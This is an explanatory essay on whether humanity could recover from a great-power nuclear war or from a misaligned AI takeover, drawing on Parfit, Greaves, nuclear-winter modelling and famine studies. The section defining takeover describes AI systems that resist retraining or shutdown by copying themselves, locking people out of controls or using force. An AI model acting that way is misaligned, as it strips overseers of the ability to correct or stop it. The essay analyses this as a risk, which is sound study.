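# Great-power nuclear war and misaligned AI takeover: which loss could humanity recover from?

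## The two catastrophes and what makes a loss permanent

Great-power nuclear war and misaligned AI takeover could each end human civilization or permanently damage it. In a great-power nuclear war, major nuclear states, such as the United States, Russia or China, use many nuclear weapons on one another. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with unintended goals gain decisive power over humanity's future.

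A great-power nuclear war could kill billions, yet many researchers expect the survivors to rebuild. An AI takeover might kill fewer people (in some versions, very few) and still last forever. This is the basis for the argument that takeover is the worse risk for the long-run future, even if war is more likely. Some words in that argument, especially "recover", have more than one meaning, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

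### Great-power nuclear war

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The world total peaked at roughly 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of the remaining warheads.

That total overstates what a war could use in its first hours. About 2,400 of the warheads are retired and waiting for dismantlement, and more than half of the others are in storage. Some 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, which means that they sit on ballistic missiles ready for launch at short notice, and nearly all of them are Russian or American. The figures by country come from Kristensen and colleagues:

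| Estimated warheads, start of 2026 | Deployed | In reserve | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 0 | 620 |
| All nine countries | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

China's arsenal is much smaller and less ready for use, though it is growing faster than any other. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, a projection that appears to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as Russia or the United States, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International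 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The three countries are closer in numbers of missiles and bombers. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, counts 659 deployed for the United States and 540 for Russia, both as of September 2022, and about 492 for China in 2025.

No treaty has limited these forces since February 2026, when New START, which capped the deployed long-range weapons of Russia and the United States, expired. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. As Lewis points out, the three governments had already said most of this in January 2022, and only the dialogue is new.

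In a large exchange, each side would fire at the other's missile silos, submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts, and perhaps at its cities and industry as well. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so the first wave could be over on the first day. The two largest arsenals have roughly 3,570 deployed warheads between them. That is a rough ceiling on the first wave, because crews would have to load reserve warheads before using them, at bases that might already have been destroyed. Many long-range warheads have yields of a hundred to several hundred kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. Each explosion flattens buildings and starts fires over a wide area. An explosion near the ground also throws up dust that falls downwind as radioactive fallout.

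Other harms would reach countries that took no part in the war. Trade in fuel, fertilizer and medicine would break down. Soot from burning cities might also rise into the stratosphere and cool the planet, an effect scientists call nuclear winter.

### Misaligned AI takeover

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they like instead of writing its goals directly, so it can end up misaligned, with goals that differ from the ones they intended. Misalignment alone may result in nothing worse than a bad product. A takeover also requires the system to have power that people cannot take back.

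Suppose a government and its largest companies hand more and more work to AI systems, including research, logistics, running data centres and eventually a good part of the military. The systems do the work well, and people stop checking most of it. Then somebody tries to retrain some of them or shut them down, and the systems prevent it by copying themselves elsewhere, locking people out of the controls, or using force. A takeover has happened if nobody can overrule them from then on.

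In an AI takeover, a competent system pursues its own aim and resists correction. In AI misuse, a human wants the harm and the AI helps, as when a terrorist group designs a virus with a chatbot's assistance or a general seizes the state with an army of obedient robots. In an AI accident, a system fails at its job. Warning software that mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles could cause an enormous disaster, but the survivors would still be in charge and could switch the software off. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If the general's robots turned out to have plans of their own, the misuse would become a takeover.

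People also disagree about how good the comparison with nuclear weapons is. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that this comparison is wrong because it suggests a sudden blow. On that view, AI disrupts global systems in slow and uncertain cascades, and nuclear winter is the better analogy. This is a fair objection to anyone who imagines takeover as a single sudden event, but the definition of takeover doesn't require speed. If people drift into dependence on AI systems over twenty years and then find that they cannot get out, they have lost as much control as they would have lost in a week.

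The definition also doesn't require anyone to die. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, describes a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas. The essay still counts this as an existential catastrophe. An older argument about nuclear war helps explain why.

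### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is plainly worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99 per cent war or the one between the 99 per cent war and extinction.

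Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He expected most people to think the opposite, because the 99 per cent war accounts for nearly all the deaths. In a world of eight billion people, it would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would add 80 million.

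The reason is how much time lies ahead. Parfit wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill less than a second. Extinction would eliminate all the history still to come, but a war that leaves 80 million people alive may not.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that future people would never have. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about science, art and moral progress, including progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements of these kinds are probably still to come. So the argument does not depend on utilitarianism, although it does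 assume that a long future would contain a lot that is worth having.

Parfit's argument also assumes, mostly implicitly, that the survivors' descendants would rebuild civilization. Only then is a war that kills 99 per cent of people so much better than extinction. If 80 million people survive but their descendants remain subsistence farmers until a volcanic eruption or asteroid kills them all, most of the billion years is lost too, and the gap between that outcome and extinction is much smaller.

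*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent instead of 99. Participants first ranked the outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said which gap was greater. Parfit had guessed right, since only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the American ones chose the gap between 80 per cent and everyone. These shares rose to 50 and 39 per cent when participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and to 77 and 67 per cent when they read that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way.

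In the British sample the share also doubled, to 47 per cent, when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The same change had a weaker effect among Americans, too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues take the British result as a sign that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what comes later. But the long run does matter to people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked why extinction would be bad, and the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Much of the disagreement with Parfit may therefore come from what people picture happening after the catastrophe, more than from a settled view that the far future doesn't count.

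### Existential catastrophe

Researchers often use "global catastrophe" loosely to mean any event that gravely harms people across most of the world. They have not agreed on a minimum death toll, but a great-power nuclear war would qualify on any reading. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have held.

That wording is one of several in use, which Greaves (2023) surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The most cited definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, since extinction destroys that potential too. Both intend their definitions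 to include disasters that leave people alive. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

Greaves concludes that a loss of "potential" has to mean a loss of *expected* value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, almost nothing would ever destroy it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it. The best future is still possible, yet nearly everyone would want to call the dictatorship's arrival an existential catastrophe.

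To measure that loss, Greaves compares it with the loss from immediate, painless extinction. Write V for the value of the future, C for the catastrophe and X for extinction. As a fraction, the loss is then

(E[V] − E[V if C]) ÷ (E[V] − E[V if X])

where E stands for expected value. C is an existential catastrophe if the fraction is large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent as a cut-off but finds 50 per cent reasonable too. Extinction scores exactly 1. The dictatorship scores 0.99 if life under it adds nothing of value and an overthrow would restore everything. Now take a war that leaves a 95 per cent chance of full recovery and a 5 per cent chance of a future worth nothing (these numbers are invented). It scores 0.05. The war is a global catastrophe of the worst kind and still falls far short of either cut-off.

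The permanent-loss fraction of a catastrophe is the expected share of the future's value that is lost for good if the catastrophe happens. This fraction is more useful for comparing two catastrophes than a yes-or-no label, which leaves out how much is lost.

"For good" makes permanence a separate condition from the size of the loss. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in torment in the twenty-first century, with everything returning to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of value could equal that from extinction. Greaves requires permanence to exclude such temporary cases, because the disasters that worry people in practice are the ones that keep value lower at every later date.

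People can also live with a permanent loss without knowing that it is permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a liberation that will never come. The catastrophe happens on the day the regime takes power. If the public later discovers the truth, the news is dreadful, but the discovery does no further damage to the future. Greaves therefore wants "E[V if C]" to reflect what the event itself would cause, not what somebody would infer from hearing about it.

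### Three senses of recovery

After a catastrophe, a world can recover in population, when the number of people returns to roughly what it was. It can recover in industrial technology, when people again have power grids, factories, modern farming and the knowledge to run them. And it can recover in prospects, when the chance of a good long-run future is about what it was before.

Humanity could recover its population and industry without recovering its prospects. Suppose that a nuclear war kills half of humanity. Two hundred years later, ten billion people are alive, with better hospitals and computers than today's. But a single totalitarian government rules the planet, most people live badly under it, and its surveillance is so thorough that it has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. Population and industrial output have fully recovered, but humanity's prospects are almost entirely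 gone.

The war's permanent-loss fraction should include some of that loss if the war helped the regime come to power, but none of it if the same regime would have arisen in peacetime.

An AI takeover could go wrong in this way without a collapse first, and all the damage could be to humanity's prospects. The population would not have to fall, and technology might advance faster than ever.

### The argument in four premises

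Philosophers were weighing nuclear war against lasting domination well before they worried about AI. During the Cold War people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communist rule or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question was too narrow, perhaps above all because it left out the effects of nuclear war on future generations. For McMahan those generations were a reason to take the war more seriously. In the argument about AI they appear on the other side of the scale, because the domination is what is supposed to last:

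1. Civilization would probably recover from a great-power nuclear war.
2. Humanity would probably never reverse a misaligned AI takeover.
3. Most of what is at stake in either catastrophe lies in the long future.
4. Nuclear war is not so much more probable than takeover that the difference in probability makes up for the difference in permanence.

The conclusion is that misaligned AI takeover is the worse long-run risk. Under premises 1 and 2, the permanent-loss fraction is low for war and high for takeover. Premise 3 is the reason for comparing those fractions rather than death tolls. Premise 4 is needed because risk depends on probability as well as size. With the invented fractions above, 0.05 for war and 0.99 for takeover, war would have to be about twenty times as probable as takeover for the expected losses to be equal.

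"Recover" in premise 1 has to mean that humanity regains its prospects. Even if humanity survived a war and rebuilt every factory, the permanent-loss fraction could still be high if the rebuilt world were stuck with something terrible. Regaining population and technology matters to the argument because prospects probably depend on both, but it doesn't establish the premise by itself.

Premise 2 is a claim about lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less open than before. It also assumes that the world after the takeover would be bad, since an irreversible takeover that produced a good world would be little loss. Premise 3 combines a factual claim about how long the future could be and how much it could hold with an ethical claim about how much the lives of people who do not yet exist should count. Someone who thinks future lives count for little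 could accept the other three premises and still think the nuclear war is worse.

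## How much a nuclear war would cool the Earth

The argument's first premise, that civilization would recover from a great-power nuclear war, depends heavily on how much the Earth cools afterwards. Blast and fire would ruin the countries under attack, but a nuclear winter would reach every country, including those that might otherwise help the rest, and would kill mainly through hunger. Published estimates range from a slight cooling that fades within about five years to a drop of more than 9°C in average global temperature. The low estimate is for a much smaller war, but that explains only part of the difference.

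The idea that nuclear war would cool the Earth dates from the early 1980s. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that nuclear weapons would start forest fires that burned for weeks and produced thick smoke. Richard Turco and colleagues published the first climate calculations in 1983. They considered burning cities the greater danger, because a city has far more to burn per square metre than a forest. Later studies softened the most extreme predictions but kept the basic result, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). Some also assumed wars larger than today's arsenals allow. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (US National Academies, 2025) notes that a major 1985 study assumed 25,100 detonations. That is more than twice the number of warheads that now exist.

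### From targets to soot

The amount of smoke depends on where warheads explode as well as how many there are. A warhead that hits a missile silo on the prairie burns grass and crops, while one that explodes over a city burns timber, furniture and stored fuel. In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) regard the number, size and targets of the weapons as the greatest uncertainty, and one that research cannot reduce.

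Each explosion gives off a flash of heat that can light fires kilometres away, and a blast wave follows. The blast can put out some of the flames, but it also breaks gas pipes and leaves smouldering rubble that may flare up later. The National Academies committee found that researchers do not understand well how the blast and the fires interact.

If enough fires start at once, they may merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises over the whole burning area and pulls in wind from every side. Firestorms can carry smoke very high. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists the usual conditions for one, based on the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings alight at the same time, light winds, and at least 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre.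 Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven ground.

Estimates of the burnable material, or fuel load, vary widely. Blocks in wartime Hamburg held between 120 and 470 kilograms of wood per square metre. For the fifty main urban targets in India and Pakistan, the atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and colleagues calculated 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre from population density and data on richer countries. An Atlanta suburb that other scientists have used as a stand-in held about 9. Old fires are a poor guide to the fuel load of a modern city because building materials and fire standards have changed.

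Only part of what burns becomes soot (black carbon), the component of smoke that absorbs sunlight best. For cities, estimates of that fraction are largely guesswork. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a Stanford lecture by Toon.

### From the fire to the stratosphere

How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Hess points out that the boundary between the two is 16 to 19 kilometres up over India and Pakistan but only about 11 kilometres at the latitude of Hamburg. Smoke from most American, European or Russian cities would therefore not have to rise as far to reach the stratosphere.

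A large fire can make its own thundercloud. Water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and gives off heat, which drives the plume higher. But the cloud may also rain and bring soot back down. Toon's group assumed that rain would remove 20 per cent of the soot. The National Academies committee calls the removal of soot by rain and cloud a major unknown.

Soot that remains in the air after the first days can keep rising without a fire beneath it, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises. This process is called self-lofting. Scientists observed it in August 2017, when forest fires in British Columbia put a few tenths of a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. Coupe and colleagues report that only a few per cent of the smoke was soot, yet it rose from about 12 kilometres to more than 20 within weeks. So if a city fire carries soot to the top of the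 troposphere, sunlight can lift it into the stratosphere unless rain removes it first.

### The cooling in climate models

Coupe and colleagues produced the standard estimate for a great-power war. They assumed that the United States and Russia would explode 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each on urban targets. Toon's group had calculated that such a war would produce 180 million tonnes of soot, and Coupe and colleagues reduced this to 150 million to allow for rain removing more of it. They placed the soot in the upper troposphere over the two countries during one week in May, without simulating the fires, and then ran a detailed climate model for twenty years.

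In the simulation, soot spreads through most of the Northern Hemisphere in a week and drifts into the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks. For the first six months, the ground receives only 30 to 40 per cent of its normal sunlight. The global average temperature drops by more than 7°C in the first year, and twelve months after the war it is 9.5°C below normal. Much of the Northern Hemisphere freezes in summer. The soot particles gradually stick together and fall, and about 37 per cent are left after three and a half years. Sunlight returns to normal after roughly ten years, but the oceans have lost so much heat that the planet stays 0.5 to 1°C below normal for up to fifteen years.

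An older, coarser model gave nearly the same cooling for the same mass of soot, which is some reassurance about the step from soot to cooling. The figure of 4,400 warheads is harder to defend, because the two countries have only about 3,570 deployed and a real attack would use many of them on silos and bases away from cities. But the average warhead in the two arsenals is larger than the assumed 100 kilotons. Producing 150 million tonnes of soot is probably a bad case even for a large war, but it is possible.

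Researchers have studied a much smaller war more closely, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's cities. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, simulated this war with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere and found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. In the simulation, killing frosts shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. Toon and a larger team studied a war between the two countries again in 2019 because both arsenals were growing. Hess reports that they assumed 100 Indian and 150 Pakistani weapons and estimated 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot, three to seven times as much as Mills and colleagues had used.

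A limited war between great powers might produce a similar amount of soot, but the newest results show much milder effects than older ones suggested. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. They simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia, starting on 1 January. More than two-thirds of it was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. In years six to fifteen, the world was 0.17°C cooler than normal with 12 million tonnes and 0.62°C cooler with 24 million. With the smallest amount, the planet was slightly warmer than normal in the first summer, because hot smoky air radiated heat down to the ground.

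Some places cooled more than those averages. With 20 million tonnes of soot, parts of the northern continents were about 8°C colder than normal in the first two months. Doubling the soot more than tripled the long-term cooling, because a thicker cloud heats up more and a larger share of it rises above the height where rain can remove it. The cooling from a large war therefore can't be estimated by scaling up the results for a limited war in proportion to the soot. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely and stops well below the heights that soot reached in Coupe and colleagues' simulation, so the rapid loss of soot may be partly due to the choice of model.

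Soot also damages the ozone layer, because it heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, analysed simulations in which 150 million tonnes of soot destroyed about 75 per cent of the world's ozone at the peak. Smoke shaded the ground at first, but six to ten years after the war the ultraviolet index, on which anything above 11 counts as extreme, passed 35 in the tropics. For the 5-million-tonne war, better modelling of the chemistry has nearly doubled the estimated ozone loss, to about 40 per cent. The direct toll looks small beside the other effects of a war. Xu and colleagues project up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century after the small war, and somewhat fewer skin cancer deaths than normal after the large one. They did not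 quantify the damage to crops and wild plants, which could matter more.

### The Los Alamos dispute

All the climate simulations described so far begin with the soot already high in the air. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to estimate how much would get there. They simulated the fireball, fire and plume for the same war of a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, using the Atlanta suburb as the target. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million of Mills and colleagues, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain removed most of it. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter, and the effect on global temperature was small and faded within five years.

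They also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed in the upper troposphere and got much the same cooling as earlier studies. So the two sides disagree about the fires and their smoke, but largely agree on the cooling that soot causes once it reaches that height.

Alan Robock, a long-time colleague of Toon's, published a critique of the Los Alamos study with Toon and Charles Bardeen in 2019. According to Hess, their main objection was that the simulated suburb contained far too little fuel. They calculated that it had 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the area that would catch fire and about 9 in the wider area, whereas a firestorm needs 40. The Los Alamos team had also simulated only 40 minutes of burning, although the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours, and had assumed dry, stable air in which no thundercloud could form and lift the smoke. Robock's side argued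 that because the simulation never produced a firestorm, little could be learned from it about the worst case.

The Los Alamos team replied with new simulations. Raising the fuel load from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kilograms multiplied the soot by about six, because such a dense fire runs short of oxygen. The team added that its original simulation had overstated the soot 10 to 100 times by treating all the burned fuel as soot. It defended its short simulations by arguing that paper and other light fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that reaches high altitudes.

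In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, because concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that burns poorly. They also accepted that the heat from condensing water needed more research, but said rain might well remove more of the soot than the 20 per cent Mills and colleagues had assumed.

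Robock's side is surely right that a suburb cannot represent a dense city. But the other side's point about the oxygen shortage is serious, because earlier estimates applied fixed rates of burning and soot production regardless of how much fuel there was.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) tested how fuel density affects cooling, using a different pair of models, one for the plumes and one for the global climate. With fuel as dense as in a crowded city, the hundred weapons cooled the planet by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. With suburban fuel, there was little or no cooling. Even in the severe case, the soot affected the Earth's energy balance for only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work.

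Wagman's group worked at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, and the cooling it predicted depended on the fuel it assumed. This complicates the common suspicion that scientists' conclusions follow from where they work. Ross observes that university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling, while weapons scientists have tended to doubt it. Both groups have a stake in the answer, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. That is a reason to check everyone's assumptions, but it can't settle how a city burns.

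It is also unclear how far the Los Alamos result applies to a war between great powers. Reisner reported in a 2019 seminar that simulated 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce firestorms, which suggests that it might apply quite well. But Reisner also estimated that attacks on 50 to 100 cities in one region could significantly affect the climate, and a large exchange could easily exceed that number. Larger warheads also start wider fires, and Toon's group expects smoke to enter the stratosphere much more readily once a fire is over about 10 kilometres wide. The burned area at Hiroshima was about 4 kilometres across. The Los Alamos work is therefore much less reassuring about a great-power war than about the war it was designed to study.

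### How the uncertainties multiply

Suppose that in a great-power war 500 warheads explode over cities and each burns 50 square kilometres. The total burned area is 25,000 square kilometres, somewhat smaller than Belgium. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is then

burned area × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Two people could agree on the war and still choose very different values for the last three terms:

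| | Low values | High values |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per square metre | 10 kg | 100 kg |
| Share of fuel that becomes soot | 1% | 5% |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | 20% | 80% |
| Total fuel burned | 250 million tonnes | 2,500 million tonnes |
| Total soot produced | 2.5 million tonnes | 125 million tonnes |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.5 million tonnes | 100 million tonnes |

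All of these values are plausible. The low fuel load is close to that of the Atlanta suburb, and the high one is below the estimates for Hamburg. If the Los Alamos team overstated its soot 10 to 100 times by counting all the fuel, the true share is between 1 and 10 per cent. Mills and colleagues assumed that 80 per cent of the soot would escape the rain, while the Los Alamos simulations suggest that even 20 per cent could be too high.

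The two totals, half a million and a hundred million tonnes of soot, differ by a factor of 200, though no single input differs by more than a factor of 10. The smaller amount would probably cool the surface only slightly, while the larger is two-thirds of the amount in Coupe and colleagues' simulation.

Mixing high and low values gives eight possible totals, six of which fall between 2 and 25 million tonnes. The average is about 21 million, because the worst combination contributes 60 per cent of the sum. So a severe winter probably accounts for much of the risk, even if it is unlikely. High values also tend to occur together, because denser fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts more of its smoke, though a shortage of oxygen has the opposite effect.

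### The National Academies report and the UN panel

The National Academies committee published its review in June 2025 and did not pick a winner. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any size of war to any amount of cooling. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task. It did propose four wars for other researchers to model:

- a large exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads
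- a moderate strategic exchange, with 400
- a war between regional powers, with 150
- a single detonation

Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals. The committee thinks they would more likely fire about half, since a government would hold weapons back to defend itself against other countries. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce nearly 70 million tonnes under Coupe and colleagues' assumptions. The total would be much lower if most of the warheads hit silos and airfields.

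The committee judges that each step from the war to its effects on society adds to the uncertainty. Scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about how cities burn and what the fires emit, and even less about what leaders would do in a war or how societies would respond to the cold. The committee therefore wants many research groups to run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

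The evidence doesn't rule out either a slight cooling or a severe winter after a great-power war, and nobody has a well-founded probability for either, so it isn't safe to assume a mild outcome. An argument for recovery that works only if the cooling is slight would not support the first premise if the winter were severe.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. As of October 2026, no US federal agency had set up a programme for the research the committee recommended, according to CISAC. The United Nations, which last studied the subject in 1988, is preparing its own assessment. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, whose 21 members cover fields from atmospheric science to economics, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

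New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reported that Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos is a member of the panel. Dubey helped write the reply to Robock. The deputy chair, Tomonaga, is a survivor of the atomic bombings. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported that, at the launch, Tomonaga hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". That claim goes well beyond what any of these climate simulations can establish. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that the panel was still at work in November 2026. Its report to the General Assembly is due in 2027.

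## Famine, survivors and the chance of human extinction

In a severe nuclear winter, cold and dim light would shorten growing seasons or end them. Governments would probably stop exporting food, and farms would run short of the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides that modern harvests depend on. Billions of people could starve without bringing humanity close to extinction, so mass starvation and extinction need separate evidence.

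### From cold to hunger

Much of the later work on this famine starts from a 2022 estimate by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues. They simulated the climate for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then put the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the changes at sea into a model of fisheries. For all other crops, they assumed the average loss of those four.

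With 5 million tonnes of soot, the four crops yielded 7 per cent fewer calories on average over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since international records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes the loss reached about 50 per cent, and with 150 million tonnes about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. Catches of wild sea fish would fall less than harvests, but they could not fill the gap because they supply only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

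To estimate how many people would die from the loss of food, Xia's team had to guess how people would behave. They assumed that stored food would be gone after the first year and that no country would trade food. They also assumed that half of the grain now fed to animals would go to people instead, and that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive, and give everyone else nothing. This rationing rule keeps the estimated death toll down, because equal shares of too little food could starve everybody.

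| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly (millions) | Without food at the end of year two (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is the American-Russian war that Coupe and colleagues simulated. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year of the food data, so the worst famine would kill about 80 per cent of them. In that case the food supply falls by about 99 per cent in the United States, Russia and China and by 65 per cent in India. Australia can still feed itself, mainly because its wheat grows about as well as before or better.

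These deaths depend on how food is traded and shared as well as on the cold. If trade had stopped in 2010 without a war, about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, would have lacked enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the table's first row. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still have grown enough for everyone, provided that people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across borders. The 2.5 billion deaths in the 47-million-tonne row therefore depend on a failure to share. With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food even if people took all these measures.

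Xia's team left out adaptations that would make the famine milder, such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses or producing food without sunlight. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, killing frosts, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light, which would make it worse.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) considers the loss of industry separately from the cold, using simulations of a world where industry stops making fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Stocks carry farms through part of the first year, then yields fall everywhere, most sharply where farming is most intensive. A nuclear war could cause such a breakdown by destroying factories or by knocking out power grids with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions. The combined loss from cold and missing supplies is smaller than the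 sum of the two, because fertilizer doesn't help a field that is too cold to grow wheat.

### How much of the famine people could prevent

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, reached a much more hopeful result for the same 150 million tonnes of soot. They took their crop losses from Xia's team but made different assumptions about how people would respond.

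Rivers and colleagues calculated month by month, over ten years, what share of the world's people could have 2,100 kilocalories a day. With no trade and no adaptation, the share in the worst month was 15 per cent, close to the 19 per cent that Xia's team had found under similar assumptions. Then they added one measure after another:

| Measures, each row adding to the one above | No food trade | Food trade continues |
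|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks, and people eat before animals | 51% | 69% |
| New "resilient" foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods are those that depend less on a normal climate. Farmers in the tropics would plant potatoes, sugar beet, rapeseed and wheat, which tolerate cool weather. Coastal countries would farm seaweed. Paper mills would turn wood and other plant fibre into sugar, and new factories would grow edible bacteria on natural gas. If countries did all of this and kept trading, there would be slightly more than enough food for everyone. Without trade, roughly 2.5 billion people would still have nothing to eat.

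Rivers and most of the other authors work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes research on these foods, but they acknowledge that this is a best case. The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times world output in 2016. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. The plan also requires working banks, power grids and transport, and between $30 million and $300 million of research and trial projects before the war. A war between great powers would destroy much of the industry needed for this work.

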